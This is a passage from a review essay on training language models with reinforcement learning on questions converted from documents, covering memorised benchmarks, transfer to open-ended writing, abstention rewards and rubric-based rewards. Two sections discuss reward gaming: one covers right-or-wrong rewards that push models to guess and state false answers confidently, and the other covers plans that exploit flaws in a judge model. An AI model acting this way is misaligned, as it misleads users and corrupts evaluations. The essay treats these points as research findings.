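No filter on the new questions can remove what the base model has already seen. Wu and colleagues measured this by showing models the first 60% of a test problem and asking them to continue. The table gives the share of problems whose remaining text they reproduced exactly:

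| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often when the question itself had been cut off. Its score dropped to zero on newer tests, which is strong evidence of memorisation, since a model that was good at guessing how problems end would do well on those too.

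This matters for Webscale-RL, in which Cen and colleagues trained a Qwen model. More than half of its gains over the best baseline came from MATH500, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the improvement is better mathematics rather than better recall of old problems. The baselines started from the same model, but their training might have brought out less of what it had memorised.

### Telling recall from reasoning

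A similar problem affects the training questions. A base model's pretraining data usually includes Wikipedia and much of the public web, the main sources of converted questions. If the model has memorised the article about the bank, it can answer "40%" without calculating it, and the verifier gives it the same reward as a model that did the calculation.

Next-sentence prediction is even more vulnerable to memorisation, because a model that has memorised the article can recite it. Passages the model knows perfectly do little harm because they give no training signal. Half-remembered passages are worse because the model's attempts get mixed results, so training can reward the attempts that recall the text best.

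Generating new problems can rule out recall. Wu and colleagues made random arithmetic expressions of adjustable length and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with different rewards. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that memorised test problems explain most of the gains from random rewards on MATH-500.

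That conclusion may be too strong. Arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more ways than being new to the model, and the Python habit that Shao and colleagues identified may help less with long sums. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B also improved substantially after training on incorrect rewards, although it showed weaker signs of recalling memorised problems than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Memorisation and existing habits probably both contribute.

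Researchers could apply the truncation test to source documents before converting them. If a model can complete an article from its first half, questions from that article will mostly test its memory.

### Does reinforcement learning add knowledge?

In Rad and colleagues' equations, a model that never answers a question correctly can never learn to do so. They conclude that RLVR strengthens reasoning the base model already has and can't reliably extend it. But they analyse each question separately, so they leave out skills that a model learns on one question and uses on another.

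Experiments suggest that this transfer happens. After training on correct answers, Zhu and Kang's model solved more problems than the base model, even when both had many attempts. Training on wrong answers left the model up to 6.1 points behind the base model when both had more than one attempt. On random arithmetic, Wu and colleagues' model exceeded the base model's estimated ceiling after training with correct rewards. Both results concern mathematics, where a model can reach a new answer by combining steps it can already perform.

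Facts are different because a model usually can't work them out and has to remember or guess them. If there are five plausible dates for the central bank's loan, a group of eight random guesses includes the right one 83% of the time, and the reward identifies it. If the question asks for an obscure official's name and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, a group of eight will almost never succeed. Reinforcement learning can therefore add a fact only if the model can guess it, whereas ordinary pretraining trains the model on text that states the fact.

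The results for converted questions also suggest that training helps models use knowledge they already have. Mathematics questions alone produced most of the 7B General-Reasoner's gain on MMLU-Pro, and they are very unlikely to have taught it law or history. The choice of source text made little difference to RLP's scores. Hsu and colleagues based their questions on research papers partly so that models might gain new knowledge, but they leave open whether this happens.

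A more direct experiment would be to convert documents published after the base model's training cutoff into questions, train the model on them, then test it on different questions that depend on the same facts. A model that learned only to repeat "the third day" might answer the original question correctly but fail when asked whether the central bank lent before or after the bank had lost 40 million.

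## How much of general knowledge becomes checkable

Papers on converted questions commonly claim to extend RLVR to general knowledge. Ma and colleagues write of reasoning "across all domains", and Cen and colleagues aim to preserve the full diversity of pretraining text. Such claims can mean at least four things:

- Training covers more subjects, such as history and commerce as well as mathematics.
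- Within a subject, it covers more kinds of question, including explanations and disputes.
- Practice on checkable questions also improves work that no program can check, such as essays and advice.
- The reward depends on what is true, and not only on what a document states.

A method could achieve one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### More subjects

The new datasets do reach beyond mathematics and code, though some go much further than others. To see what people ask chatbots about, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 5,000 prompts by subject. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of chat requests. The last row below gives their result, next to the shares in three converted datasets:

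| Collection | Mathematics | Programming and computing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextbookReasoning | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| GooseReason-0.7M | 35% | 42% | 23% |
| Webscale-RL, by source | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| Chat prompts | 4% | 24% | 72% |

The Webscale-RL row counts only the dedicated mathematics and programming sources, so the true shares of these subjects are higher. It is still the closest of the three to the chat prompts. Lifestyle makes up more than 8.6% of Webscale-RL, while lifestyle, food and travel make up 10.6% of the chat prompts. Commerce is further behind, at a little over 3.3% compared with 10.2% for business and finance. (UltraFeedback is an imperfect guide to what people want, since about a third of these prompts came from FLAN, which researchers assembled from older academic datasets.)

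Covering a subject is only useful if models get better at it. Ma and colleagues break down their SuperGPQA results into 13 broad disciplines. These are the changes after training in nine of them, in percentage points:

| Discipline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +7.8 | +7.3 | +7.9 |
| Engineering | +7.3 | +7.2 | +6.5 |
| Medicine | +6.8 | +7.8 | +6.1 |
| Economics | +7.1 | +9.1 | +5.2 |
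| Sociology | +13.3 | +13.3 | +3.4 |
| Philosophy | +11.5 | +6.6 | +3.7 |
| History | +4.6 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Literature and arts | +4.5 | +3.6 | +0.4 |
| Law | +0.1 | +6.5 | −1.9 |

The 4B and 7B models improved in all 13 disciplines, which is good evidence that the training helps outside science. But the strongest model improved by 6 to 8 points in science, engineering and medicine, hardly at all in history and literature, and got slightly worse in law.

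The training data may have contained too little history and law. Yin and colleagues describe the questions as mostly scientific and technical, with smaller shares from business, economics and history. History and law questions may also depend more on facts the model doesn't know, and reinforcement learning rarely adds such facts.

A more basic problem with this evidence is that SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, so they contain only questions that a machine can mark. The training questions also had to be ones a machine could mark. A higher history score therefore shows improvement in the part of history that was easiest to check, and we can't tell from it whether the model got better at explaining why a government fell. None of the 12 benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, or the seven that Cen and colleagues used, requires the model to write an essay or give advice.

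### More kinds of question

Every claim in the bank passage can become a checkable task of some sort:

| Claim | Most suitable task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The bank lost 40 million of its 100 million in deposits | Short answer | Calculate the share |
| The central bank lent on the third day | Short answer, if the question names the bank | Recall or guess the day |
| Depositors hurried because the bank could not pay everyone at once | Choice among options | Recognise the right explanation |
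| Most historians think the central bank should have lent sooner | Short answer | Know what most historians think |
| Some reply that a rescue would have rewarded reckless lending | Short answer or options | Know that some historians argue this |

So no claim is lost completely, but the tasks train only a few skills. None of them requires the model to explain the bank run in its own words or to work out whether the central bank should have lent sooner. A model could learn which side most historians take without being able to follow their argument.

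Prediction rewards can use every sentence, including those about the dispute, but they measure how well the model predicts one author's words, not how well it judges the dispute. Probability rewards can also use long reference answers. Tang and colleagues tried this with proofs, though in smaller experiments by others, the models mostly stopped reasoning.

Pipelines don't try to convert everything. Because Webscale-RL requires self-contained documents and short answers, it could reject a page that develops a long argument. If it keeps the page, the question will probably be about a name or number that the argument mentions in passing.

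Keeping only questions with reference answers under ten words would remove more than two thirds of the NaturalReasoning dataset, which didn't require short answers. This figure may overstate the loss for simple facts, because the dataset's questions were meant to be difficult and easier ones would probably have shorter answers.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a document's content ends up in the questions, but the published figures for Webscale-RL allow a rough estimate. The training experiments imply about one question for every 670 tokens of source text, or roughly 500 words. The bank passage contains five claims in 64 words. At that density, 500 words would contain about 39 claims, and a single question would test one or two of them. Most web pages contain fewer claims per word, so the real share is higher, but probably still below 10%. The share is low partly because the pipeline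 writes at most three questions per document, and writing more would raise it.

It wouldn't be difficult to properly measure how much of a text's knowledge survives conversion into questions. *AFCS* (2026) describes a test for Wikipedia articles that a model has rewritten as training text. A judge model checks a list of single facts from the original article and decides whether a reader could recover each exact claim from the rewritten version. A rounded number or an answer that is only implied counts as a loss. Researchers could run the same test on a set of converted questions. However, each fact consists of a subject, a relation and a value, so the test suits dates and amounts better than arguments.

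### Open-ended work

If training on checkable questions also improved essays and advice, it would matter much less that a program can't grade them. The benefit could be large, because writing made up about a quarter of ChatGPT use and 40% of work-related messages in an analysis cited by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*.

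Some evidence already suggests that skills carry over between formats. Lu and colleagues found that multiple-choice practice helped a model write complete programs. But tests can also check programs, and the paper leaves law and medicine to future work.

Yin and colleagues directly tested transfer to open-ended requests. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the source of the prompts and the type of reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from WebInstruct-verified, or chat prompts from UltraFeedback. In some runs, a verifier compared the final answer with a reference answer. In others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without a reference answer.

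They then gave the models the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A judge model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. The last two columns show how often the trained model won, in per cent:

| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule-based verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
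| Web questions, General-Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Even with a verifier, training on the web questions raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 35.1%, but training on mathematics problems raised it nearly as much, so the breadth of the questions added little. Much of the gain probably came from the base model learning to answer and then stop. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 2.2% after training on the web questions. More questions didn't help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which Ma and colleagues trained on 46 times as many, scored 30.3% and 65.0%.

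A fairer test starts with a model that already follows instructions. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct:

| Training of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.6 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Web questions, General-Verifier | 42.6 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 47.2 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Here, the converted questions barely improved the model's open-ended responses. They didn't improve its mathematics either, so it may have learned little from them.

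The open-ended scores come from a judge model, and a reward model trained on human preferences probably gives high scores to much the same things. This gives chat training an advantage that has little to do with the quality of the responses. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the Qwen models instead, chat training's lead over the web questions on AlpacaEval shrank from 26.1 points to 10.5, which is still a clear lead.

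Training on chat prompts raised Qwen's MATH500 score almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. At least for small base models, a higher exam score therefore doesn't show that the model needed checkable questions on the exam's subject.

Training on the broader web questions after the chat prompts lowered the AlpacaEval score only from 61.2% to 60.4%, whereas training on mathematics lowered it to 52.2%. Variety in the questions may therefore help a model keep its conversational skills, even if it doesn't create them.

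Other studies also found that checkable practice alone is not enough. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, compared several reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics with their own models, which they trained on 7,500 real user requests with a reward model. The models trained on mathematics averaged 10 to 25 points lower in chat and creative writing. Reasoning did help their own models in chat. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat tests when trained to reason before responding, and 35.8 after the same training without reasoning. Long reasoning seems to help with open-ended requests as long as the reward covers them.

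*Vero* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. Training on 500,000 examples without open-ended requests made the model worse at conversation. Adding open-ended tasks, graded by a judge model, raised its average on three tests to 70.6, compared with 64.8 for the original model.

The most promising evidence of transfer comes from questions made from preference data instead of documents. Zhang and colleagues took about 20,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and trained models to pick the preferred one, which a rule can check. They then tested how well the models wrote their own responses. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 40.8 over seven tests, up from 32.7 before training, while ordinary training with a reward model reached 37.5. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the lead over reward-model training was only 0.5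 points.

This suggests that learning to recognise a good response can help a model write one. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on choices, its written responses became very short. They fixed this by adding reward-model training on about 1,000 ordinary prompts. Their comparison doesn't include that training alone, so it's hard to tell how much the choices contributed.

### Guessing and "I don't know"

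A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of correctly guessing the day on which the central bank lent. A guess earns an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing would still earn a higher average reward if the chance were 1%.

General-Reasoner makes this worse by penalizing responses that omit a final answer, so a model that explains in ordinary prose that it doesn't know scores lower than one that makes up an answer.

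All RLVR has this problem, but it should be worse for converted questions about facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning longer.

No published study appears to have measured whether training on converted short-answer questions makes models invent more answers, but research on RLVR in general gives some reason to expect it. *KARL* (2026), citing earlier work, describes standard RLVR as making models more confident, less likely to decline a question and more prone to hallucination (presenting false information as fact).

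The usual remedy is to give some reward for declining to answer. If "I don't know" receives a reward of 0.3, guessing is better only when the guess has more than a 30% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward of this kind considerably reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) cites an experiment in which using three reward values instead of two reduced hallucination by 19.1%.

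Trainers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, as Chandak and colleagues did with forecasting questions. Their model became better calibrated on ordinary exams too. This is the closest existing result for converted questions, although stating a low probability isn't the same as declining to answer.

### Rubrics drawn from documents

Rubrics are the main attempt to reward the kinds of answer that short questions and options leave out. A rubric lists what a good response should contain and gives each point a weight. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge model scores a response from 0 to 4 on each criterion. Dividing by 4 gives scores s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 1, and the rubric reward is their average, weighted by w₁ to wₙ:

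R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here is an invented rubric for the question of why the bank's depositors hurried to leave, with scores for one response:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| The bank could not pay everyone at once | 3 | 4 out of 4 |
| Each depositor therefore had reason to leave before the others | 3 | 2 out of 4 |
| The response connects this to the speed of the withdrawals | 1 | 0 out of 4 |

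The reward is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 7, or about 0.64. The response can use any wording. An incomplete explanation gets partial credit, so a question the model never answers perfectly can still give a training signal.

Language models usually write the rubrics as well. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science from existing reference answers. *ARES* started from pretraining documents instead and produced 100,000 questions with rubrics in ten domains. Over seven benchmarks, training on these questions worked better than continued pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. The gains were particularly large on open-ended tasks, at 6.4 points in healthcare and 15.5 in instruction following. This is fairly direct evidence that ordinary documents can supply useful rewards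 for open-ended work.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged the results. A program extracted research goals, and a rubric for each, from published papers in several fields. Qwen3-30B-A3B received a goal and its constraints and wrote a research plan. A frozen copy of the model from before training graded the plan. Only the copy could see the rubric, which gave it an advantage over the model writing the plan without having to be larger.

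Experts then compared plans from the trained model and the original model, and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. They also approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. Because people made the comparison, a plan that only exploited flaws in the judge model was less likely to win. But the experts judged only written plans, so their ratings don't show whether the research would have worked.

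Rubrics also require more judging. If the judge marks each criterion separately, a question with eight rollouts and 7 to 20 criteria needs 56 to 160 verdicts instead of eight.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses both this cost and a second weakness, that different responses can get the same total. In the bank example, a response that fully explains why each depositor would leave first but only half-explains the shortage of money also gets 0.64. The paper's method judges a selection of the criteria and accounts for how well each one separates good responses from bad. With Qwen3.5-4B, it scored an average of 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four sets of rubric-marked questions.

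Rubrics probably work best alongside checkable questions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either alone.

### Truth and agreement with a text

Short-answer questions inherit the mistakes in their source documents, as the bank's corrected loss figure showed. Multiple-choice questions and next-sentence rewards have the same problem. If the article gave a false explanation of the bank run, training would reward the model for choosing or predicting that explanation.

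A rubric for whether the central bank should have lent sooner could require a response to cover both the case for an earlier loan and the worry about reckless lending. This would encourage balanced answers, which is an improvement on asking what most historians think. But the rubric would give no credit for a good argument that historians on both sides had missed.

Judging answers by whether they agree with a source text may do little harm for simple facts, because encyclopaedias and textbooks are usually right about dates and names. The danger is greater in subjects where sources are often outdated or one-sided, since a pipeline that processes one document at a time can't detect these problems.

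Some converted questions can be checked independently. A pipeline could recalculate what share 40 million is of 100 million, though most don't. In forecasting, an event settles the answer and many outlets report it, so an error in one article would conflict with the others. But these questions have definite answers, such as a number or a winner's name, so the reward is most closely tied to the truth on questions that were already the easiest to check.
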